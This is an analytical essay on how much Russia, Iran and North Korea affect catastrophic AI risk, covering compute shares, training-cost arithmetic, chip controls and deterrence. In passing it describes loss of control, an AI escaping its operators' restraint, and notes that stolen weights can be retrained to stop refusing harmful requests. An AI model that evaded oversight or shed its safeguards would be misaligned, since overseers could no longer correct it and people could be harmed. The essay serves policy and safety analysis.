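# How Much Russia, Iran and North Korea Matter to Catastrophic AI Risk

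## The states, the technology gap and the kinds of catastrophe at issue

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that AI will cause, or help people to cause, harm on the scale of millions of deaths or a lasting loss of human control over events. Most writing on how governments might lower that risk concerns the United States and China, because companies there build nearly all of the most capable systems. Strategists disagree about how much other states matter. Some think a state far behind the leaders can hardly change the risk, whatever it intends. Others think states such as Russia, Iran and North Korea could do great damage with AI they did not build, because all three have experienced hackers and little stake in any arrangement the United States and China might reach, and Russia and North Korea also have nuclear weapons.

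### The revisionist label

Scholars of international relations call a state revisionist if it seeks to change the existing international order, and a status quo state if it is broadly content with that order. Governments also use the term "revisionist", mostly for their rivals. The Trump White House's *Preserve Peace Through Strength* (2017), part of that year's National Security Strategy, named China and Russia as revisionist powers and classed Iran and North Korea separately as "rogue states". That distinction has since faded. *Revisionists Rising* (2025), from the Indian think tank Observer Research Foundation, groups all four as the states commonly described as revisionist.

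The label "revisionist" may not explain much. In *Revisionism revisited*, Krickovic (2022) criticised stretched concepts and a bias towards the status quo, and proposed sorting revisionist states by how much they want to change and what means they will use. Kustermans, de Carvalho and Beaumont argue that even such typologies are incomplete, because conduct is revisionist only relative to the ends and means that members of an international order accept. The political scientist Andrew Latham observes in *What is a ‘revisionist’ state, and what are they trying to revise?* that respected analysts now apply the term to the United States as well.

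Moscow, Tehran and Pyongyang reject the label, and each describes its aims in terms of security. The Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow think tank, says fairly openly that Russia is dissatisfied with the present order and wants one that better serves Russian security and development. It also finds revisionist behaviour in Turkey, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. Iranian officials point to attacks on their country. In *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, a senior member of parliament questions what the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is worth to a country whose nuclear sites foreign aircraft have bombed, and stresses military deterrence. North Korea presents its arsenal as a deterrent against the United States. In its annual threat assessment, ODNI (2026), the office that coordinates the American intelligence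 agencies, partly agrees about the motive but adds that the same weapons threaten targets in South Korea. These accounts are self-serving, but they still matter for prediction because a government that expects to be attacked may take risks with a new technology that a secure one would refuse.

### How developers make and run a frontier model

The frontier means the most capable AI models at a given time, together with the developers and states able to build them. A frontier model is a very large neural network, made up of layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a number that sets its strength, and these numbers are called the model weights. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers produce them. Staff first collect and clean a vast amount of text, images and other data. In pre-training, the network then processes billions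 or trillions of examples while an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. This takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The processing power is called compute, and analysts often measure it in chips or arithmetic operations.

Pre-training produces a base model with broad knowledge but unpolished behaviour. In post-training, developers refine the model on selected examples and reward it for good answers, which takes less compute but a lot of labour. Inference means running the finished model. One copy needs a tiny fraction of the chips used to train it, though newer "reasoning" models need more compute because they write out intermediate steps before they answer. Running thousands of copies at once still requires a data centre.

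So the costs fall very unevenly. Training a model requires an industrial base, but the result is a file of weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without its developer, so many companies keep theirs on guarded servers and sell access over the internet. Other developers publish their weights, which lets anyone download, run and alter the model, and the developer then has no practical way to recall it.

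A state can also acquire some of a closed model's abilities more cheaply, and without its weights, through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used the outputs of its reasoning model R1 to fine-tune a second model, V3, reportedly for about $10,000, excluding V3's pre-training. Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have distilled models with as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model. Because distillation requires a model that already exists, a state can use it to follow the frontier more closely but cannot advance the frontier by distillation alone.

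China, the fourth state on the usual list of revisionists, differs from the other three in that it trains near-frontier models itself. ODNI calls it the most capable competitor in AI, judges that it aims to displace the United States as global leader by 2030, and names no other rival in its discussion of the technology. China is still behind, however. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the capacity of Huawei's AI data centre in Inner Mongolia at just 7% of that of the world's largest, in Tennessee. Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, also publish the weights of strong models. China therefore matters to the dispute both as one of the two powers whose choices everybody agrees are important and as a supplier to states that could never have trained such models themselves.

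A distant state is one that cannot train a frontier model with its own chips, money and people. Most countries fit this description. Epoch AI estimates that about 72% of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. The definition does not depend on hostility, so Portugal is also a distant state.

### Russia, Iran and North Korea at the end of 2026

Russia is the strongest of the three. Sberbank and Yandex train their own language models, but the country is nowhere near the frontier of AI. Its army has hard experience with drones, some of them autonomous, from a war in which ODNI says each side counters the other's devices within weeks. ODNI also rates Russia a persistent and advanced threat in cyber attack and espionage, and reports that it keeps gaining access to American networks for later use. Russia is a peer of the United States in nuclear weapons. *Nuclear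 disarmament era in reverse*, The News' summary of figures from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), gives each country a stockpile of roughly 3,700 to 4,400 warheads, with more than 1,700 deployed. Gabbard (2026), in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI*, told Congress as director of national intelligence that the most dangerous Russian threat is an escalating conflict, in Ukraine or elsewhere, that leads to direct hostilities and nuclear use.

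Iran ends the year much weaker than it began. Israel and the United States attacked it on 28 February, eight months after a 12-day bombing campaign. In March, Gabbard described its government as intact but largely degraded, and its economy as bleak, which leaves Iran little to spend on chips. Its hackers have done best against poorly defended targets, such as those in Albania, and ODNI notes that they struggled to stop or respond to Israeli cyber attacks in the 2025 war. They can still hurt a company. In March, a group linked to Iran claimed to have erased 200,000 systems at an American medical technology firm.

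Iran has no known nuclear weapon and has long denied wanting one. Before the 2025 strikes it held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*; a bomb needs about 90%. Nobody outside Iran now knows for certain where that material is. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visited the Bushehr power plant in September and have seen no other site. The agency does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant that Iran declared at Isfahan in June 2025, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), citing a confidential document. Members of parliament are debating whether to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Fars* (2026), dated 23 November, the head of the parliament's security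 committee promises a quick exit law once the leadership decides.

North Korea has the least AI of its own among the three states, but its methods may be the most useful for obtaining other people's. Its operatives take remote jobs at foreign companies under false names, and ODNI warns that this insider access endangers even well-defended targets. They also steal money on a scale that no other government attempts. Gabbard says cryptocurrency thefts probably brought in $2 billion in 2025. Some of the proceeds pay for weapons. The German broadcaster DW reports SIPRI's estimate that the country may have about 60 assembled warheads and enough material for at least 30 more. Its missiles can reach all of the United States. Munitions sales to Russia, trade and theft have raised its foreign earnings to their highest level since before the heavy sanctions of 2018.

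ODNI advises against treating Russia, Iran and North Korea as a bloc backed by China. North Korean and Iranian arms have helped Russia in Ukraine, and Chinese trade has helped Russia and Iran withstand sanctions, but ODNI finds these dealings limited and mostly bilateral, and thinks that talk of an "adversary alignment" overstates them. If one of the three obtains a dangerous model, the other two will not necessarily get it soon afterwards.

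### Four routes to catastrophe

"Catastrophe" covers several chains of events, and a state can be irrelevant to one and central to another. Four of them come up repeatedly.

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and nobody can stop or correct it. In mass-casualty misuse, the system obeys a user who asks for help with, for example, a biological weapon or an attack on a power grid. The standard scientific surveys cover both. Bengio and colleagues classify loss of control under malfunctions and weapons under malicious use, and they report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons.

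The third route is war between nuclear-armed or great powers. AI might contribute by speeding up decisions, by feeding leaders false information, or by becoming something states fight over. The fourth is the collapse of an agreement that governments had made to prevent the other three, such as a cap on how much compute anyone may use for training. Such a collapse causes harm only through the other routes, by removing a protection against them, so it would be a mistake to estimate four separate chances and add them up. A state can also weaken an agreement without withdrawing from it. ODNI notes that Russia suspended the data exchanges required by the New START nuclear treaty while keeping to its central limits on numbers, so the United States could no longer check those limits in the agreed way.

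Much of the dispute depends on a further distinction, between frontier risks and fixed-capability risks, which applies across these routes. A frontier risk arises only from the most capable models of the day. Loss of control is the usual example. A system more capable than all others might escape all restraint, but when a laggard trains its equal three years later, the leaders have stronger systems with which to contain it. A fixed-capability risk arises once a model passes a set level of ability, even if the frontier has since moved far beyond it. If a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, it can still do so in five years, when many more people may have a copy. Being far behind keeps a state from causing a frontier risk by its own research, but only delays it from causing a fixed-capability risk.

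Some risks do not fit neatly into either category. Loss of control would be a fixed-capability risk if a runaway system of a given strength could do irreparable damage whatever defences it faced. Conversely, better vaccines or more secure networks can raise the level of capability at which misuse becomes catastrophic. Governments have not always separated the two categories either. The Bletchley Declaration, issued at the first AI Safety Summit in 2023, listed misuse, control and cybersecurity together among the risks that arise at the frontier.

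### What it means for a state to matter

In the dispute over AI risk, a state matters by how much the chance of catastrophe would change if it acted differently. An intelligence agency, by contrast, ranks states by the threat they pose to its own country's interests. A state's weight here is the size of the difference between the chance of catastrophe if it does what observers expect and the chance if it takes some other course that is really open to it. With invented numbers, if those chances are 10% and 9.9%, the state accounts for a tenth of a percentage point, whether its government is friendly or loathsome.

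A state can be very hostile and still have little effect on the chance of an AI catastrophe. North Korea's theft of $2 billion in cryptocurrency is a serious crime and a hostile act, but it affects that chance only if the money buys something that would affect it. A friendly state that sold advanced chips carelessly could matter more than an enemy that had none to sell. A weak state may also have its largest effect through stronger ones, as when a theft or a false alarm leads Washington or Beijing to do something it would otherwise have avoided. Any estimate of the gap has to include those reactions.

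The measure has one known defect: it can give several states a score of zero even when they jointly cause a failure. Suppose an agreement fails if any one of three states breaks it, and all three intend to. If any one of them had complied, the other two would still have broken the agreement, so each scores zero. The remedy is to assess the states as a group as well as individually. For Russia, Iran and North Korea, this means asking what would change if all three acted differently at once, even though they rarely act together.

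## The case that states far from the frontier barely matter

Measured this way, Russia, Iran and North Korea may matter very little, even together. The argument is that dangerous abilities appear first in American and Chinese models. If the developers of those models fail to get through a new level of ability safely, the catastrophe happens before states far from the frontier have played any part in it. If the developers succeed, those states reach the same level later. By then the leaders have studied such models, fixed the weaknesses that such models can exploit and built something stronger, so what the other states do hardly affects the outcome.

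This conclusion needs four premises:

- Loss of control starts where developers build the strongest models.
- A few owners hold most of the world's compute, and nobody else can assemble enough to compete.
- Distant states get only what others already have, so their getting it adds little danger.
- A leader's defences stay ahead of a laggard's attacks.

Much of the support for the premise about compute comes from writing about competition rather than catastrophe. Kiselev (2026), in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, blames Russia's technological stagnation on weak property rights and a small ruling circle, and describes GigaChat, Sberbank's language model, as a niche product for the home market. The diagnosis for Iran is similar: sanctions helped its technology companies grow in the 2010s, until members of the elite expropriated them. The historian Chris Miller, in *In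 the global AI boom, Russia is conspicuously absent*, calls Russia a bit player, though one that has smuggled in thousands of chips for drones. A poor competitor can still be dangerous, so this evidence bears on risk only in combination with the other premises.

People who want Washington and Beijing to negotiate rely on the argument more directly. In *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023), Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison described the United States and China as the only two AI superpowers and thought this gave them a brief chance to agree on limits. They wanted a wider international order later, so their claim is mainly about where to begin. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, implicitly goes further. In both of its endings, the settlement that matters is between American and Chinese AI systems, and other governments play little part.

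### Who has the compute

Nobody keeps a register of the world's AI chips, so estimates depend on what analysts count. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covers 500 AI supercomputers and attributes about 75% of their total performance to the United States and 15% to China. Epoch AI gave the same shares for May 2025, but it estimates that the dataset held only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance in March 2025. The Federal Reserve (2026), whose staff used Epoch AI's data, treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds because they include only verified systems.

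Newer estimates track where chips go. The figures given earlier for the period since 2022, 72% for the United States and 10% for China, come from Epoch AI's work on customs records and include chips that China makes itself. Epoch AI last updated its chip import database on 12 November 2026.

According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China by then, about a third of the country's total compute. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the same date, up from 63% in early 2024.

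The location and ownership of chips don't show who uses them, because a company can rent computers in another country. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates use directly, but only for five leading developers. The writer Dror Poleg charts training compute using Epoch AI's database of notable models. In data to August 2026, the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated compute used to train frontier models.

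There is no comparable national figure for Russia, but the available fragments suggest a very small total. An insider told RFE/RL (2025) that Sberbank had gathered about 9,000 graphics processors, the usual chips for training AI, since February 2022. Nobody has confirmed that number. Microsoft bought nearly 500,000 in 2024 alone. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Even if the Sberbank number is right and every one of its chips is as fast as an H100, which is a generous assumption, Broadcom shipped that much computing power about every ten hours.

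Russia is also struggling to buy more. A Wall Street Journal analysis of United Nations trade data, carried by To Vima, found that annual imports of AI chips were 84% lower than before the war. Buyers can get some through China or Central Asia, but not in large numbers. Russian manufacturers hope to make 28-nanometre chips by 2030, which the leading producers could do in 2011. Herman Gref, the head of Sberbank, went to China in May to ask for its most advanced chips and got no deal, according to Charter97 (2026), a Belarusian news site retelling a Reuters report. Even a deal might not have helped with training straight away. Tom's Hardware notes that Huawei's Ascend 950PR is mainly for running models, and that its training counterpart was not due until the end of this year.

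Then, in October, Ukrainian drones hit the data centres of Sberbank and Yandex. The damaged sites had about 11% of Russia's data centre capacity, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026), and full repairs could take up to six months. Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026) reported that all three Yandex supercomputers were out of service indefinitely. One of them, Chervonenkis, was Russia's most powerful publicly disclosed supercomputer.

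Russia looks stronger when measured by its number of cloud clusters with AI chips. The Gaidar Institute's *Kirill Chernovol* (2026), an account of one of the Moscow institute's researchers, cites OECD data showing about seven such clusters run by Russian companies, which is comparable to Japan or Singapore, against 27 in China and 22 in the United States. But this measure leaves out size, so a cluster of a thousand chips counts the same as one of a hundred thousand. Chernovol in any case expects the American and Chinese duopoly to last, because catching up would cost more than most countries can afford.

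### How long a small stock of chips would take

A rough formula shows what a state could do with a stock of this size:

training time = operations needed ÷ (number of chips × speed of each chip × utilisation)

A state with 10,000 chips, slightly more than the number reported for Sberbank, would need about 7.9 years to complete a training run of 10²⁷ operations. This assumes that each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of an H100, and that utilisation, the share of the chips' top speed that goes into useful work, is 40%. Together the chips would do 4 × 10¹⁸ useful operations a second, so the run would take 2.5 × 10⁸ seconds.

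Real Russian hardware is slower. Yandex's *Supercomputers* page lists 1,592 Nvidia A100 chips in the Chervonenkis supercomputer. Each chip performs about 3.1 × 10¹⁴ operations a second on this sort of work, so if the machine were working, the same run would take it about 160 years.

But developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with fewer operations. If the number needed falls to a third each year, then after three years the run needs one twenty-seventh as many operations, and the state with 10,000 chips finishes it in about 107 days.

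The result depends heavily on how fast the compute requirement falls. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a set level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. That is a 2.8-fold fall each year, close to the assumed threefold. But their range for the halving time was wide, roughly 5 to 14 months. After three years of progress, our state's training run would still take 16 months at the slow end of that range and under three weeks at the fast end. The data stop in 2023, so today's rate may lie elsewhere in that range or outside it.

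At the threefold rate, a patient government would finish earliest, after 2.9 years, by waiting just under two years and then training for about eleven months. Starting at once or waiting the full three years would take longer. This estimate is optimistic because it leaves out staff, data, electricity and failed runs, and assumes that the state learns of each new method as soon as the leaders find it.

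The leaders also keep advancing. By Epoch AI's count, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. (Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* gives a factor of 3.3 a year, but for the total stock of chips since 2022.) If the leaders' training runs grow at the lower rate, after three years they will use about 16 times as much compute, and each operation will achieve 27 times as much. The leaders will then be roughly 420 times beyond the level that the distant state has just reached.

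### Why being behind protects against some dangers only

For frontier risks, this arithmetic mostly favours the argument. A state that reaches today's level in 2029 will find the leaders far above it.

The result is quite different for fixed-capability risks. The training run shrinks from 7.9 years to under four months without the state buying any more chips. The resulting model is just as dangerous even though somebody else has built one 420 times beyond it, unless the leaders have used their lead to improve their defences.

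So the premise about defence depends on whether the distant state's lag is longer than the time defenders need to act on what they learn from the leading models. Helen Toner, a policy researcher, calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an adaptation buffer. During that time, defenders in the leading countries have plenty of machine labour. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, faster than compute itself, and those agents can search for software flaws. But a flaw that an agent finds in an afternoon may stay open for years in a hospital or power station whose operators cannot easily switch off the old equipment. New vaccines also take time, because they have to be tested in trials and manufactured.

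The lag may also be short. Sberbank executive Alexander Vedyakhin put Russia about six to nine months behind the United States and China, ThePrint reported in November 2025. In September 2026, Gref said that Russian models were about half a year behind Chinese ones because they lacked compute, according to Computerra (2026), a Russian technology magazine. Sberbank's executives have reason to understate the lag because the bank has its own model to promote, and Vedyakhin did expect the gap in computing to grow. Even so, it's odd that a country with so few chips can claim to be this close. Part of the explanation is that Russian companies don't start from scratch. According to The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency*, even the most sophisticated private ones now build on Chinese foundations.

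That is decent evidence that distant states get what others already have, and that concentrated compute does not keep them years behind, since they can use the results of other people's training. Theft would shorten the lag further. These states could still add danger. Thousands of people may have downloaded a model before anyone in Pyongyang did, but most of them have no laboratory, trained staff or means of delivering a weapon. A government can have all three, and it doesn't have to hide from its own police. However, a state with experienced weapons scientists may have little to learn from a model that would greatly improve an amateur's chances.

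The reasoning about loss of control also has a gap. Leaders might get through a dangerous level of ability because they had fixed the weaknesses such a model could exploit, or because they had handled the model carefully, such as by keeping it on guarded servers, monitoring it and limiting its access to other systems. If a careless government later runs an equally capable model without those precautions, only the fixes would still protect anyone, and the government would be taking the same risk with fewer safeguards. The leaders would by then have stronger systems to respond with. The argument depends on whether those would be enough, which chip counts can't settle.

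### How long a bargain between two powers would last

The case for a deal between the United States and China alone is fairly simple. On the figures above, the two countries hold roughly 80–90% of AI compute and do nearly all frontier training. If both governments capped training at today's level, a state with 10,000 chips would need almost three years to reach the cap, and far more chips to go much beyond it in a reasonable time. Bringing Russia, Iran and North Korea into the negotiations would give each of them bargaining power in return for restraint about models they cannot yet build. The arithmetic behind this case seems right to me for the first few years.

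A cap, however, changes the conditions that made distant states unimportant. Those states were far behind because the frontier kept moving. Once the leaders agree to stop at a given level of ability, the frontier stays fixed, and every improvement in training methods brings everyone else closer to it. The leaders also give up building the stronger systems that might have contained a lagging state's. A cap only on the number of operations used in training would erode their lead less, because they could still use better methods within it. But their systems would then keep getting more capable, which the cap was presumably meant to prevent.

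On the assumptions above, a two-power bargain could be enough for about three years. That period would be longer if the two governments also slowed the spread of chips and new methods, and shorter if somebody stole a model already at the cap. After that, the two governments would need either the consent of other states or some way to coerce them, and holdouts would start to matter.

### Whether the concentration will last

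The present shares are the result of a building boom that is only a few years old. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) do not seem to regard the current lead as secure, since *The Compute Coalition* says democracies have a narrow window in which to pull ahead. Miller points out that Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are spending billions to become centres of AI.

Kazakhstan is the most interesting case of a neighbour where Russia might rent computing power. The Kazakh company Freedom Holding has announced a $2 billion AI centre and ordered Nvidia's B300 chips, as Charter97 reports. In November President Tokayev told Vladimir Putin that Sberbank and Yandex were welcome in the Kazakh market, according to AsiaOne's *Kazakhstan boosts AI co-operation with Russia* (2026). That invitation was to sell services, not to use Kazakh computing power, and Nvidia's terms of sale may rule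 out such use. If Russia could rent computing power there, though, it would have less need to own it.

Most pressures over the next few years seem to favour further concentration of compute. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from a Washington think tank, finds that chip production now limits how fast even American companies can build, which leaves little for small buyers under sanctions. China's position may weaken too. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. The premise about compute therefore holds up reasonably well, but it supports the case less than it appears to, because a state can reach a fixed level of ability with a share of world compute that shrinks every year.

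### Raising the risk without building anything

A state far from the frontier can also directly affect the countries leading in AI. When war with Iran threatened shipping through the Strait of Hormuz this year, Epoch AI judged that a prolonged crisis probably would not derail data centre construction, but could slow it and disrupt Gulf investment in AI. Iran could do this with almost no compute of its own, though a slower build-out would not be a catastrophe and might lower some risks. Ukraine, which also trains no frontier models, used drones to put Russia's best-known supercomputer out of action.

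An American company that believed a rival had stolen its newest model might cut short its safety tests to stay ahead. A false warning during a crisis could start a war between nuclear powers, and Russia's warheads work without AI. The argument for ignoring distant states depends on the assumption that only the leaders in AI affect whether they get through each new level of ability safely. If outsiders can make the leaders hurry or fight, that assumption is wrong, however few chips the outsiders own.

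## The case for denying AI to rogue states and terrorists

Outsiders can also do harm directly if they obtain a model that is itself dangerous. The best-known plan for preventing this treats AI much as governments treat uranium. It appears in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. The paper defines superintelligence as AI that far surpasses the world's experts at nearly every intellectual task.

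They want superpowers to deter one another from seeking superintelligence by threatening sabotage, and to compete in safer fields such as chips and robots. For "rogue actors" they recommend nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous AI capabilities from spreading to more states or groups. Hendrycks explained the difference in a podcast, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025). He argued that a superpower has little interest in an AI with expert knowledge of viruses, but a weak actor might use it to make a biological weapon. The United States and China would both be safer if nobody else had such an AI, so Hendrycks expects them to cooperate on this despite competing over much else. This is a fixed-capability risk, so even an old model would be dangerous if it were capable enough.

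### Three levers

Compute security means knowing where the advanced chips are and keeping smugglers from moving them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to monitor shipments, keep track of stocks and use chips that can report their location. Hendrycks also favours inspections, round-the-clock tamper-evident cameras, heavier penalties for breaking export controls, and proof that owners have scrapped the chips they write off. Manufacturers could add some of the security features through a firmware update, without redesigning the chip. Nobody currently keeps a register of where the chips are, and the scale of smuggling into China suggests how much diversion it would have to be used to detect.

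Information security protects the model weights, which a thief can copy without the owner noticing any loss.

AI safeguards target a model's users. Companies that make DNA to order can screen orders for known pathogens and refuse dangerous ones. An AI company can similarly train its model to refuse some requests, filter questions and answers, and close the accounts of people who keep trying. In the podcast, Hendrycks said testing a chatbot for malicious uses took about a week and protections against biological misuse were fairly easy to add. Hendrycks expected more friction once AI agents acted on people's behalf, because courts might hold companies liable for what the agents did, and thought that reasonable.

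Chip controls, information security and safeguards each depend on the other two. Someone with stolen weights can run the model on far fewer chips than inspectors would be looking for, and can retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests. Guarding the weights achieves little if a subscriber can get the same help by asking the model. A developer who publishes the weights gives up both information security and safeguards.

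### How far the comparison with weapons materials goes

Compute security is modeled on the control of fissile material, the plutonium or highly enriched uranium at the core of a nuclear bomb. The basic physics of a bomb has been public for decades, but most groups can't build one because they can't get the material, which only large, conspicuous plants can produce. Advanced chips are similar in that few companies can make them and buyers can't copy them. Chemical precursors, the substances used to make nerve agents, are a closer match to chips in one way, because many have ordinary industrial uses. Governments therefore license and track sales of them instead of banning them.

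Hendrycks also borrows a political argument from nuclear security. The United States wants Russia to keep track of its own fissile material, even though the two are rivals, because neither gains if terrorists get some. If the same is true of chips, countries that distrust each other could still cooperate on tracking them.

But the comparison gets weaker with time. The amount of uranium in a bomb hardly changes from year to year, while the compute needed for a given level of AI ability keeps falling. If it falls by two-thirds each year, a training run that needs 10,000 chips today will need about 370 in three years. Even at the slow end of the range that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues measured, it would need about 1,700. To keep the same capability out of reach, inspectors would have to track smaller and smaller stocks of chips, eventually including stocks that a university might own.

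*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It lists other differences between AI and nuclear weapons that critics raise: AI has uses across the economy, it is digital and hard to detect, and private organisations do much of the research. Hatz still finds the comparison useful, partly because it helps to know which nuclear policies would fail if applied to AI.

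Denial had its limits even for nuclear weapons. In December 1993 Les Aspin, President Clinton's first defence secretary, gave a speech published in the Federation of American Scientists' *Counterproliferation Initiative* (1993). He was not reassured by claims that would-be nuclear states were decades behind the West, because a country forty years behind in 1993 had the technology that the United States had in 1953, when it already had fission weapons. Laptops were by then at least as powerful as the supercomputers Americans had used to design thermonuclear weapons in the 1960s. Aspin concluded that denial would not be enough, so he also gave the Pentagon the task of protecting against weapons that spread anyway. People who put resilience first in AI now reason similarly.

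### How governments and terrorists came to share a category

The word "rogue" comes from American defence policy. Ronald Reagan was already denouncing "outlaw states" in 1985, according to American Foreign Relations' *Post–cold War Policy*, but officials built a military strategy around such states only as the Soviet threat faded. Michael Klare's *The Rise and Fall of the Rogue Doctrine* (MERIP, 1998) describes how, in November 1989, about a week after the Berlin Wall opened, General Colin Powell proposed to President George H. W. Bush that the armed forces prepare for regional wars against well-armed Third World countries. Bush announced the new approach on 2 August 1990, hours after Iraq began invading Kuwait, and many people took it for a response to the invasion.

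The Hoover Institution identifies a speech Clinton gave in Brussels about Iranian and Libyan missiles as the first official use of "rogue state". Aspin seems to have used the term earlier, in a 1993 speech. He also grouped such governments with terrorists, describing the new danger as a handful of nuclear devices "in the hands of rogue states or even terrorist groups". A few months later, *Confronting Backlash States*, by Clinton's national security adviser (Lake 1994), called for strategies to contain and eventually transform such regimes, and named five: Cuba, North Korea, Iran, Iraq and Libya.

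After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American policy linked rogue states and terrorists even more closely, for fear that terrorists would attack with a weapon supplied by a government. *Prevent Our Enemies from Threatening Us, Our Allies, and Our Friends*, a chapter of the George W. Bush administration's 2002 National Security Strategy, described rogue states as brutal at home, contemptuous of treaties, hostile to the United States, determined to get weapons of mass destruction and supportive of terrorism. The administration wanted to stop these states and their "terrorist clients" before either could use such weapons. An official quoted by DVIDS, the American military's media service, said that the list of states seeking these weapons and the list of states sponsoring terrorists were "virtually identical".

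Lake's list did not include Russia. Aspin treated it as a partner in keeping nuclear material safe, and the 2017 National Security Strategy still separated it from the rogue states. So Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang inherited a category made for states like North Korea and Iran, with no obvious place for Russia. They also use the category loosely, since terrorists are their main reason for nonproliferation, but Hendrycks says the chip measures should keep large amounts of compute from rogue states too.

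### What the threat of retaliation can prevent

In *Nuclear Deterrence, Preventive War, and Counterproliferation*, a 2004 study for the Cato Institute, Jeffrey Record criticized treating rogue states and terrorists as the same threat. A government has territory, industry, an army and leaders who want to survive, and an enemy can threaten all of these. Record found that no rogue state had ever used weapons of mass destruction against an enemy capable of devastating retaliation. Iraq had chemical weapons during the 1990–91 Gulf crisis but did not use them against Israel, Saudi Arabia or the American-led coalition. Al-Qaeda had far less to lose and was already at war with the United States.

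Record admits that nobody can prove why an attack did not happen. North Korea has since built nuclear weapons and used none of them, which fits his view but does not prove it, for the same reason. Even the Bush administration considered deterrence "less likely to work" against the leaders of rogue states, but said that its traditional forms "will not work" against terrorists.

Keir Lieber and Daryl Press examined the fear of a handover in the Belfer Center's *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*. They found that investigators had traced 73% of high-casualty terrorist attacks to the perpetrators. For moderate- and high-fatality attacks on the soil of the United States or a major ally, the figure was 97%. Most groups have only one or two sponsors, so identifying the group nearly identifies the government behind it. A leader who gave terrorists a bomb would therefore invite the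 same retaliation as one who launched it. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation replied to this work in *New Study Downplays Threat of “Nuclear Handoff,” But Nuclear Terrorism Threat Remains* (2013). The reply has some force, because terrorists could steal a weapon from a careless government, and the threat of retaliation can't deter a transfer that its leader never chose to make.

Terrorists may not be wholly beyond deterrence either, because many groups and supporters have something to protect. *Deterring Terrorism* (Trager and Zagorcheva, 2005) sets out the usual reasons for doubting that deterrence can work: terrorists are irrational, value their cause above anything an enemy could threaten, and are impossible to find. It nonetheless argues that governments could deter the Moro Islamic Liberation Front, a rebel group in the Philippines, from working with al-Qaeda, and perhaps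 even press it into informing on al-Qaeda's local operatives.

AI makes the tracing harder. A nuclear bomb can have come from only a few places, but thousands of people might have the same AI model, so a government that gave it to terrorists could say they had found it elsewhere. The Belfer Center paper attributes its high figures more to ordinary intelligence work, such as phone intercepts and tips from allies, than to analysis of bomb material. That work would still help to find the group, but it might not show who had supplied the model. The figures also come from familiar kinds of terrorist attack, so they are weak evidence about an epidemic that might at first look natural. Record's case for deterring states is therefore weaker for help that a government can deny giving than for an open attack.

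### Where a weak nuclear-armed state belongs

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes deterring superpowers and denying AI to rogue actors. North Korea has no frontier AI project to sabotage, so the kind of deterrence Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose does not apply to it, but ordinary deterrence does. If North Korea killed a million Americans with a virus and Washington found out who was responsible, Pyongyang could expect much the same response as if it had used a missile.

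That threat is believable only in response to something so terrible. Nobody went to war over North Korea's cryptocurrency thefts, and nobody is likely to fight a nuclear-armed state over stolen model weights. The threat of retaliation may well deter North Korea's leaders from killing people with a dangerous model, but it will hardly deter them from stealing one, which they might then sell or lose. The case for denial therefore holds even if they are rational.

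Russia has a stake in the part of the strategy meant for superpowers. In the Frazier and colleagues podcast, Hendrycks suggested that advanced AI might find nuclear submarines or design an effective missile defence. Either would threaten Russia's ability to strike back after a nuclear attack. Moscow would then have at least as strong a motive as Beijing to stop an American AI project, and it has far more warheads. Treating Russia as a rogue actor because it trains weak models would overlook this.

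Iran is the only one of the three without a known nuclear weapon, and the only one that other countries have attacked to stop it from getting one. Those attacks give its government a strong reason to want something its enemies would fear.

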